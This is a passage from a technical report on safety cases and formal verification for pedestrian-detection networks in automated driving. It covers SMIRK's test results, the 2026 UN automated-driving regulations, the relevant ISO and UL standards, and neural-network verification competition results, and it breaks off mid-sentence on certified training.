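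The newer safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) deals with this problem more directly. The hazard is a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and a physics-based calculation shows that five more lead to a crash. A limit on runs of 14 misses would be clearly connected to harm, unlike a percentage of images.

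Borg and colleagues do set a limit on repeated misses. Within 80 m, 99% of five-image sequences must contain no more than one miss.

### What the tests found

A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover together. The table shows the results on the verification images, first for the detector alone and then with the monitor.

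| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the component exceeds the limit on false detections. A false detection could make SMIRK brake hard for a traffic cone, and the engineers judged that a driver would have no chance to counteract this. The monitor rejected every geometric shape. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whose bounding boxes fit badly, and braking for them would be the right response.

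The monitor also rejected many real pedestrians. Misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927, and the share of sequences with repeated misses rose to 2.3%. That exceeds the 1% allowed by the written requirement, but the test allowed 3%, so the component passed, and the verification team concluded that it had met every requirement.

The results by subgroup show which pedestrians the monitor rejected. Each percentage below is the number of misses at all distances divided by the total number of correct detections and misses.

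| Subgroup | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Walking pedestrians | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Running pedestrians | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| People partly outside the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Children look like the detector's biggest problem, and Borg and colleagues treat them that way. They explain that most of the trouble occurs beyond 80 m, where a child takes up only a few pixels and the requirements don't apply. Within 50 m, the component missed the child in 0.81% of images.

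The construction worker is a more serious problem. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses that the monitor caused, all of which were within 50 m. Each of the three pedestrian figures appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the miss rate for the worker is about 9%. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. Another requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

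The monitor arguably worked as intended, since it was trained on people in casual and business clothes, and someone dressed for construction work differed from those examples. But road workers spend more time standing in roads than most people do, and the team had included them in the ODD. Borg and colleagues don't discuss this result, and their log of known errors includes children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the worker.

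Tests of the complete system didn't reveal the problem either. The team reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, distance and direction to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 to 20 m from the car. These counted as passes because the requirement is to start braking. SMIRK ignored the geometric shapes in all 13 scenarios designed to provoke needless braking.

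### Where a proof would fit

AMLAS allows both formal verification and testing as evidence in its fifth stage. Borg and colleagues used only testing because they considered formal methods less mature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. Three years later, Paterson and colleagues still wrote that these methods do not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications.

The AMLAS template asks for more than a verifier's output. Engineers who want to use a proof must support three further points:

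- The property they proved captures what the safety requirement was meant to achieve.
- The verifier's result shows that the property holds for the model.
- The mathematical model is close enough to the real network and its surroundings.

The second point is the proof itself, and the other two are arguments that people have to make and others judge. Paterson and colleagues use fog as an example. Suppose a stop-sign detector meets its accuracy requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on some mathematical scale. The safety case then needs evidence that fog in the ODD stays below 0.5, and that the formula for adding fog to an image produces something that resembles real fog.

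In SMIRK, a certified result could cover some of the inputs that the test images miss. Suppose a verifier took 1,000 images of the construction worker and proved for 900 of them that the component still detects him under any change of up to two grey levels per pixel. This would cover slight camera noise, but not a different jacket or a person sitting on the road, and the 7% limit would remain as debatable as before.

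The proof would also have to include the monitor. The detector alone missed the worker in only 54 images, and the monitor caused the other 2,546 misses. Even if the detector had been proved robust on those 2,546 images, SMIRK would still have rejected the worker in every one. A useful specification would therefore cover the component's final decision, after the monitor and the rules have been applied.

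Engineers would also have to repeat the proof for the network as it runs in the car. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the deployed detector uses a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so they recommend rerunning the verification on the deployment hardware.

### Confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that a tidy argument can hide weak evidence. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for support and interpret ambiguous results as favorable. A diagram with a document under every claim can then look complete even if one document contradicts the claim it is meant to support. This worry is familiar in the field, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites a white paper by Leveson of MIT on the limitations of safety assurance and of the diagram notation that AMLAS uses.

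SMIRK supports the objection. The claim that the component meets all its requirements leaves out the looser test for repeated misses and the result for the construction worker. There is no sign that anyone tried to hide them, since the figures are in the published tables.

Independent review is the usual reply, and SMIRK had a good deal of it. Engineers from the company Infotiv, who had not helped develop the model, led the verification. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data plan, first separately and then together, and estimated how many problems they had not found. The paper also went through journal peer review. The independent tests were useful because they revealed many more extra misses from the monitor within 50 m than the 20 found on the developers' own test images. But none of these reviewers seems to have followed up the larger number.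 Independent review works best when the reviewers have a reason to look for failures, and most of these reviewers belonged to the project.

Another reply is to make people write down the arguments against their own claims, as Waymo does with its columns for limitations and counterarguments. Researchers have also tried to quantify confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) turns the safety argument for an object detector into a formal structure, from which software can compute confidence values linked to evidence from operation. This could expose poorly supported claims, although the values are only as reliable as the judgements used to calculate them.

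Field monitoring can reveal hazards that reviewers missed. Paterson and colleagues want engineers to check a component's performance in operation and revisit the original hazard analysis as conditions change. They cite an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that, in clinical use, classified tissue correctly but marked too little of it, a hazard nobody had identified during design. On the road, however, a missed pedestrian may leave no record, and monitoring finds faults only after they have reached the public, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

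I think publishing everything is the most convincing reply. An outsider can find the problem with the construction worker by subtracting a few numbers in Borg and colleagues' tables, which wouldn't be possible if the safety case were kept private, as a company might do.

### From a simulator to a car on sale

SMIRK illustrates the structure of a commercial perception safety case well, but gives little indication of the evidence one would contain. Like SMIRK's developers, a carmaker would have to connect hazards to requirements, justify its data, test on images kept out of training and explain what happens when perception fails. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the work on data and deployment to change most.

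The simulated world leaves out much of what makes perception difficult. Apart from drifting clouds, almost the only variation is what the researchers added, so the detector never had to distinguish a person from a road sign, a shadow or a cyclist. All pedestrians shared one radar signature, and all geometric shapes shared a simpler one. The researchers acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. They also excluded deliberate attacks from the scope.

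A driverless car would need a different way to handle unfamiliar objects, because it can't rely on a human to brake. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the safety argument for the rest of the vehicle would have to come from other sources, including industry standards for whole systems.

Newer work applies similar arguments to other kinds of driving software. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error, using a simple vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with SimLingo, a driving system whose vision-language-action model uses images and language to choose what the car does. Its list of earlier safety cases includes SMIRK and one for the part of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts how other road users will move. These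 studies bring the method closer to the end-to-end networks that carmakers now favour, but like SMIRK, they are research.

The SMIRK team's experience suggests why carmakers haven't published anything similar. Its industry partners were very reluctant to be named on anything that might imply liability, and the researchers warn that legal discussions can stop such projects completely. The team went ahead only after largely removing the record of which partner had done what and adding disclaimers that the software is for simulators only, which a company with cars on the road can't claim.

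## The 2026 UN regulation and the standards behind it

Carmakers have little to gain from voluntarily providing a safety case like SMIRK's, but regulators can require one. On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, and both require a safety case. Published accounts of the rules do not mention proofs about neural networks or any duty to make the evidence public. The technical standards that engineers use alongside such rules also mostly leave the choice of method open, but one covers formal methods for neural networks.

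### One set of requirements, two treaties

WP.29 adopted the requirements in two versions because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan, South Korea and others apply. There, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, and the other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the US, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's legal briefing *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding template. Each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law.

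Twelve parties, including the US, China, the EU and Russia, voted for the GTR, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. The treaty procedure takes longer than the rough estimate of one month that UN News reported in June.

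Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the regulation to its own approval rules quickly and says Japan and South Korea are likely to follow. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. China's delegate described a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

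The UN rules start at Level 3, where the car drives itself in some situations but needs a person to take over in others. They would cover a driverless Waymo in any country that applies them. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system and stays under Regulation 171.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and poses no unreasonable risk. Auditors also examine the company's safety management system, the procedures it uses to control risk throughout the product's life. Under proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, for example, the authority would check that a safety policy sets out objectives, describes who governs safety, and explains how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety, which a company could do even if its perception network were poor.

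The manufacturer's test environments must also be credible. Testing includes simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the simulation tools must meet set criteria. Their credibility matters a great deal for perception, as SMIRK's simplified radar signatures show.

The safety case organizes the results into claims, arguments and supporting evidence, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

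Regulators want this monitoring to reveal danger before anyone gets hurt. In October 2026, the European Commission submitted research on measurements that might do this, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a car can't record a near miss with a cyclist it never detected, a limitation that also applies to Tesla's emergency-braking counts.

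The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley notes that the draft GTR sets no single "bright-line" performance metric. A maker could therefore offer a robustness proof as evidence for a claim about perception, as AMLAS also allows, but it could presumably offer test statistics instead.

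The benchmark is a competent and careful driver, and the proposed guidance would let each manufacturer explain how it determines what such a driver would do. A manufacturer could compare its car with a reference driver, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests, or define the behaviour it expects in each situation. The proposal does not treat either approach as better.

The rules also require the system to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects", which need a definition. In May, experts discussed a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of other road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts wondered whether including animals would require cars to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting. Anyone writing a specification for a perception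 network has the same problem, because they must define "relevant" to prove that the network detects every relevant object.

### Unfinished rules for AI

Regulators are still working out what to require of the networks themselves. In December 2025 the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA submitted a paper to clarify the draft GTR's statement on artificial intelligence, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) records. Ten months later, after the rules had passed, Japan proposed a plan for dealing with end-to-end networks. It was concerned that their decision-making is opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the causes of accidents are hard to find. Japan wants the working group to identify the issues, then consider requirements specific to these networks, and then amend the rules. This suggests that the adopted text contains few such requirements.

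The Netherlands made a different proposal the same month. It would regulate AI through a company's processes, including those for managing data, developing models and controlling changes, rather than through technical requirements for the network. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid reapproving a vehicle each time its AI model changes.

That should let a maker fix a dangerous fault without waiting months for approval. But once the maker had retrained the network, a formal proof in the original application would no longer cover the cars on the road. A process rule could solve this by requiring engineers to rerun the verifier before every release. The Dutch proposal includes verification and change control among the processes, but its summary names no particular method.

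An official guidance document will explain what evidence can support each requirement. WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the May draft was meant to help apply the rules without creating new obligations. Even a passage favouring formal verification would therefore be only advice.

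### Who gets to see the evidence

The type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, but under the GTR a country can assign the review to a designated assessor. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers confirmatory testing, so an authority need not rely entirely on the manufacturer's paperwork.

Much depends on the authority that grants an approval. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities would also apply to countries that merely accept another country's approval. The British delegate answered that they would apply only to the authority granting it. If that authority's staff don't ask which pedestrians a miss rate excludes, there may be no second review where someone else could ask.

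The text of Regulation 185 makes their job harder in places. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement. The working group can correct this, and its mandate runs for another three years.

Britain has also examined whether a driving system could be approved separately from the vehicle, as lights and tyres already are. A supplier could then sell the approved system to several carmakers without repeating every assessment. The British paper warns that information might be withheld and that legal responsibility could be unclear. A carmaker that buys its perception network might know little more than the public about how the network fails.

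The public will probably learn very little from the safety cases. Accounts of the UN rules describe manufacturers submitting the safety case to an authority, but don't mention publishing it. RDW's handling of Tesla's application is the best available guide to what type approval reveals, and most of that application remains confidential.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls after the vehicles are on the road, as the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) points out in its comments on the draft GTR. The American vote for the GTR did not change this system. NHTSA explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that members should start the process of adopting all or part of a GTR into national law. A member that decides it can't must give WP.29 the reason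 in writing.

NHTSA began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), federal safety standards must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", and their test procedures must also be objective. A safety case does not easily meet the objectivity requirement, because experts can disagree about whether its argument is good enough. A formal specification would be easier to defend as objective, because for a given network, input set and property, a counterexample either exists or doesn't. But it would be hard to show that requiring formal proof is practicable for networks of the size now used in cars.

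NHTSA is so far considering the safety case only as a chapter of voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. It has more direct influence over companies that need an exemption from existing standards, for example because their vehicles have no manual controls. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption and revise them as the system develops, so it could use them to ask for evidence about perception.

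California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the operational design domain (ODD) in which Waymo operates. Consumer Reports wants any federal rule to preserve state and local authority.

The US is more open than Europe about what goes wrong. NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies must file. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its contact with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Consumer Reports wants companies to report mileage as well, because nobody can calculate crash rates without it.

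### What the technical standards cover

OICA and CLEPA told WP.29 that the UN rules build on established international standards. The table compares five that matter for a perception network. Most of the table follows a review in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026).

| Standard | Main subject | Neural networks | Formal verification of a network |
|---|---|---|---|
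| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | No explicit mention | No specific provision |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in systems that work as built | No explicit mention | No specific provision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Robustness, generalisation, explainability | Not among the recommended measures that the review lists |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Adversarial weaknesses, non-determinism | Rigorous justification required; the review names no compulsory method |
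| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks in general | The whole subject | Described |

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic ones, such as design errors. Formal proofs are already used in work towards this standard, as in NVIDIA's SPARK process. ISO 21448 applies when a network misses a pedestrian even though nothing has malfunctioned. Neither standard explicitly mentions neural networks, according to the review, so neither can be said to require a proof about one.

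ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of the gap. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to other parts of the electronics. Engineers derive requirements for the AI from sources including the safety requirements assigned to it, a definition of its input space, and weaknesses that emerge in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

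An input space can be too vague to serve as the input set that a verifier needs. For example, "pedestrians at night in the rain" is useful to someone collecting test images, but it is not precise enough for a verifier. The recommended measures in the review are weaker than proof and include redundancy, robustness testing, and training on altered copies of the data. The review's list may be incomplete, so ISO/PAS 8800 could discuss formal methods elsewhere.

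*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards don't provide that breakdown for Level 3 systems.

Suppose a maker will accept one collision caused by a missed pedestrian every 100 million miles, and its cars have to react to a pedestrian once every ten miles. That allows one such collision in ten million encounters. Somebody still has to convert that rate into a miss rate per image, or into the amount of disturbance that a robustness proof should cover. Without the conversion, a certified result might be correct but have no clear connection to the risk, a weakness that SMIRK's 7% limit shared.

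UL 4600 identifies neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a challenge and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A proof could provide some of that justification, as could a large, well-chosen set of tests.

Only ISO/IEC 24029-2 is about formal verification of neural networks. Its title describes it as a "methodology for the use of formal methods", and *AI at work* (2021), written while the standard was still a proposal, says it was intended to describe such methods for assessing robustness. ISO and IEC published it in 2023. An engineer who has decided to verify a pedestrian detector could follow it, but it is a general computing standard, and compliance is not a condition for selling a car.

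### Should regulators prescribe a method?

Industry and many regulators prefer rules that set the required result and let companies choose how to demonstrate it. In its comments on the draft GTR, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). OICA and CLEPA praise the UN rules for leaving room for innovation.

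The argument for flexibility is strong in the case of formal verification. SMIRK's developers considered formal methods too immature even for their detector, which is small by current standards. A rule requiring proofs might push makers towards networks that are easy to verify but worse at recognising people. A company could also choose a disturbance so small that its network was certain to pass, and a regulator without specialist staff might not notice. An end-to-end network would need a different rule.

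Consumer Reports has the opposite concern. It supports the safety case in principle, but warns that without independent evaluation the approach could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It also argues that comparing a system with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. SMIRK's overlooked result for the construction worker shows that such concern is justified even when everyone acts in good faith.

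In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for autonomous vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. The test would check that a car can detect and respond to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human can. Regulators could run this test now, but they can't formally verify most production networks. The test would have to vary from car to car so that makers couldn't train their networks specifically for it.

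Requiring formal verification today would be a mistake, but regulators should not accept whatever evidence a maker chooses to offer. They could let makers choose their method and still require every claim about perception to name the network version, the conditions it covers, the failures found and the groups of people most affected. Independent specialists could then check the claim, and the authority could publish a summary without releasing the network. Makers could use a proof if they had a good one, and would otherwise have to explain what their tests had missed.

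## Verification competitions: what solvers can prove about object detectors

A maker that wanted to offer a regulator a proof would need a solver that can handle its network. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that penalises wrong answers heavily, is the best public measure of what solvers can do. The organisers run every tool on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), according to Ladner and colleagues. That rate doesn't carry over to cars, because many of the problems concern small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance or sentence classification, and the few that resemble driving use small images or let only a handful of numbers vary.

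### How a solver looks for a proof

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools were converging on one approach. They propagate linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor (GPU) and use branch and bound when the bounds are too loose. A typical run goes like this:

1. The tool looks for a counterexample. It adjusts the input, within the allowed set, in whatever direction lowers the score fastest. If the result violates the specification, the tool stops.
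2. It propagates bounds through the layers. For each ReLU, it calculates a lowest possible input l and a highest possible input u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0.
3. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the ReLU is undecided, and the tool encloses its bent graph between two straight lines. For an input z, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where the tool can choose any slope α from 0 to 1.
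4. It combines the lines into a bound on the network's output. If even the lowest possible score satisfies the specification, the property is certified.
5. Otherwise it splits the problem, for example into one case where a certain ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive, and bounds each case separately. It continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or reached the time limit.

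For l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 3(z + 1)/4, or 0.75z + 0.75. It equals the ReLU at both ends, with value 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3. The gap is largest at z = 0, where the line is 0.75 and the ReLU is 0.

A toy detector shows how these steps work together. Its single input z lies between −1 and 3, and it reports a pedestrian when the score

*s = 1.6 − ReLU(z) + 2 ReLU(z − 1)*

is at least 0.4. The true minimum is 0.6, at z = 1, so the detector always reports the pedestrian. Interval arithmetic can't prove this, because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated and gets a lower bound of −1.4.

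The linear bounds do better because they keep track of z. Using the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second gives

*s ≥ 1.6 − (0.75z + 0.75) + 2α(z − 1).*

The best slope is α = 0.375, which makes the z terms cancel and leaves a lower bound of 0.1. That is still below 0.4, so the tool splits at z = 0. When z is negative, both ReLUs output 0 and the score is 1.6. When z is positive, the first ReLU outputs exactly z, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives a lower bound of 0.6, so both cases pass.

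The second ReLU was still undecided in the positive case, but its bound was already good enough. This is how branch and bound usually avoids working through all 2^n combinations of n ReLUs. It can still run out of time when many undecided ReLUs affect the result.

### The main tools

The tools differ mainly in how they represent the possible values and how they organise the search. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 72 problems in YOLO, the competition's object-detection benchmark, each tool reported as solved.

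| Tool | Distinctive method | Overall place, 2025 / 2026 | YOLO, 2025 | YOLO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with tuned slopes (α) and split conditions built into the bounds (β) | 1 / 1 | 61 | 66 |
| Vibecheck | A mixture of established methods | New / 2 | – | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | Learns from failed branches, as logic solvers do | 2 / 4 | 52 | 64 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, which record how values vary together | 3 / 3 | 40 | 50 |
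| NNV | Star sets, plus a probabilistic method | 5 / 5 | 71 | Not listed |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | New / 9 | – | 8 |

A zonotope would handle the earlier example of adding x to −x correctly, because it records that both values depend on the same input. Star sets describe the possible values with linear constraints and can sometimes give the exact set of outputs. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that shows what linear bounds can prove without branch and bound. It solved 8 of the YOLO problems, although it also ran without a GPU.

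Developers at Stony Brook University built the solver Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It gave no wrong answers in the main track and finished close behind α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021. Carmakers therefore don't need a large specialist team to get a competitive solver, though they would still need people who can judge its results.

Those results aren't always right. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check without a proof. In the 2026 main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. They want future tools to output proofs that separate software can check, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for these too.

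Rounding creates borderline cases too. A 2026 benchmark named after adaptive cruise control had only 50 problems, but α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, so the organisers must have accepted opposite answers to at least one problem. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output.

### The benchmarks nearest to driving

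Four benchmarks involve tasks similar to a car's perception. The table gives the best results for each year, excluding NNV's YOLO result for reasons explained below.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Proved / refuted, 2025 | Proved / refuted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Names the sign in a picture | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 / 43 | 0 / 36 |
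| CCTSDB-YOLO | Detector named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset | 2 | 39 | 11 / 28 | 11 / 28 |
| cGAN | Generates a picture of a vehicle ahead and estimates its distance | 5 | 21 | 9 / 12 | 8 / 12 |
| YOLO | Detects objects | 8,112 | 72 | 61 / 0 | 66 / 0 |

The three traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning they restrict weights or activations to −1 and +1 to save memory and energy. The most accurate recognises 96% of German signs. For each network, the researchers used three images and let every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably in grey levels. The tools had up to eight minutes per problem.

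No tool proved any of these properties in either year. Proofs would be hard to find because a straight line is a poor fit for an activation that jumps from −1 to +1, but most of the properties were also false. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems. Nine of the 45 used the smallest change, so at least seven of those nine must have failed. High accuracy on ordinary pictures had not made these networks robust to very small changes.

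The tools settled every CCTSDB-YOLO problem because only two numbers could vary. The cGAN benchmark also has few inputs. One network generates a small image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four other numbers to vary the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The tools try to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This property would matter in a real car, but the proof covers only images the first network can generate.

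### A detector with 845 boxes

The YOLO benchmark is the closest to a car's pedestrian detector. It uses a modified version of YOLOv2, an earlier model from the same family as SMIRK's detector. To make verification easier, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. They also trained it on deliberately altered images, which tends to make a network more robust.

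The input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 numbers. The network divides the image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, making 845 boxes in all. Each box comes with 25 numbers that give its position, the network's confidence and the kind of object. The property is:

*for every x′ in the input set, at least one box still finds the object with a confidence above the threshold.*

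The property holds if at least one box detects the object in each version of the image, even if the box differs between versions. A counterexample is a single version in which every box fails. A tool can prove the property by showing that one particular box succeeds in every version.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66 of the 72 images, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved it for 64. The time limit averaged five minutes per image. In 2025, when the rules capped the average at five minutes, α,β-CROWN proved it for 61. If the organisers changed the images between years, easier images may explain part of the improvement.

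NNV's 71 proofs in 2025 would be the best result in either year, but they may not all be exact. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and Kaulen and colleagues don't specify which benchmarks it was used for. NNV also claimed 190 proofs on a separate benchmark of small photographs, and the organisers marked 19 of them as wrong when they recounted with a small allowance for rounding. The organisers could not have detected such mistakes on the YOLO problems, because no tool found a counterexample to any of them, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 72 out of 72.

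A detector can also satisfy the property while adding any number of false boxes, including one for a nonexistent pedestrian that would make the car brake. The organisers' descriptions of the benchmark don't include the size of the permitted change or the detector's accuracy, both of which a safety case would need.

Computing time would be manageable for a detector this small. SMIRK's verification images included about 87,000 pedestrians within 50 m. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one machine about 300 days, but 100 machines could do it in three. A carmaker could fit that in before a release. Getting the method to work on the network the carmaker uses is harder.

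### From 8,112 numbers to a car's cameras

For comparison, take a colour camera with one million pixels. This is a round number for illustration, not any maker's specification.

| Input | Numbers | Compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO benchmark | 8,112 | 1 |
| One camera frame | 3 million | About 370 times |
| Eight cameras, as on a Tesla | 24 million | About 3,000 times |
| Eight cameras, ten frames each | 240 million | About 30,000 times |

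A maker might shrink the frames before they reach the network, which would reduce these ratios. The difficulty of verification also isn't proportional to the number of inputs. Most detectors use convolutional layers, where each node takes its values from a small patch of the picture. So a larger frame doesn't widen the range of each node in the first layer, but it adds nodes, many of which may be undecided. The tool then has more possible splits and needs more memory to store the bounds.

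Solvers can handle some large networks. VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, is far larger than SMIRK's detector. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet-16 problems in both years, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per problem in 2026. The problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. If only a few pixels can change, or all of them by a tiny amount, most ReLUs may stay decided even in a very large network.

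A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, closer to the size of a camera frame. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved all six of its problems in 2025, and several tools did so in 2026, but every answer was a counterexample. Solvers may therefore become useful for finding faults in production networks before they can prove much about those networks.

### Obstacles other than size

Attention layers, the basis of vision-language models such as the one Waymo uses for rare scenes, are harder to bound than ReLUs. They calculate how much each part of an image should influence the others by multiplying values that all depend on the input. The pair of lines used to bound a ReLU isn't enough for these products, so tools need other approximations.

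The competition's vision transformers, which use attention, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They classify images of 32 by 32 pixels with about 60% accuracy. Even when each pixel could change by just one grey level, α,β-CROWN, given 100 seconds per property, proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because its designers removed images for which they could find a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, so outsiders should check its proofs before relying on them.

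Detectors also need to remove duplicate boxes, because several often surround the same pedestrian. In a step called non-maximum suppression, software keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it too much. The YOLO benchmark leaves this step out and checks the network's raw output. If one pedestrian is standing partly behind another, the software may treat their boxes as duplicates and delete one. The car's list of objects would then be missing a person, even though the proof about the raw output was correct. Including this step in a proof could mean tracking how the boxes rank and overlap, and 845 boxes form about 357,000 pairs.

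Combining sensors makes the input set harder to define. Fog, for example, affects a camera and a lidar at the same time. A specification that lets their readings vary independently will include combinations that never occur, and the proof may fail because of them. If the specification links the readings instead, engineers have to justify the link. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language the competition introduced in 2026, can express properties involving several inputs and networks, but engineers still have to work out what the specification should be.

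Every property in the YOLO benchmark concerns an object that someone already knows is in the image. A verifier therefore can't reveal that the detector has missed a person nobody labelled, or a kind of object the engineers never considered, such as a mattress on a motorway. Someone has to find these omissions in the real world before anyone can write a specification for them.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

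Engineers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images. Certified training also computes bounds for a small set of changes around each image, and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. The method behind one of the 2026 benchmarks combines two measures of error:

*L = (1 − κ) L_attack + κ L_bound.*

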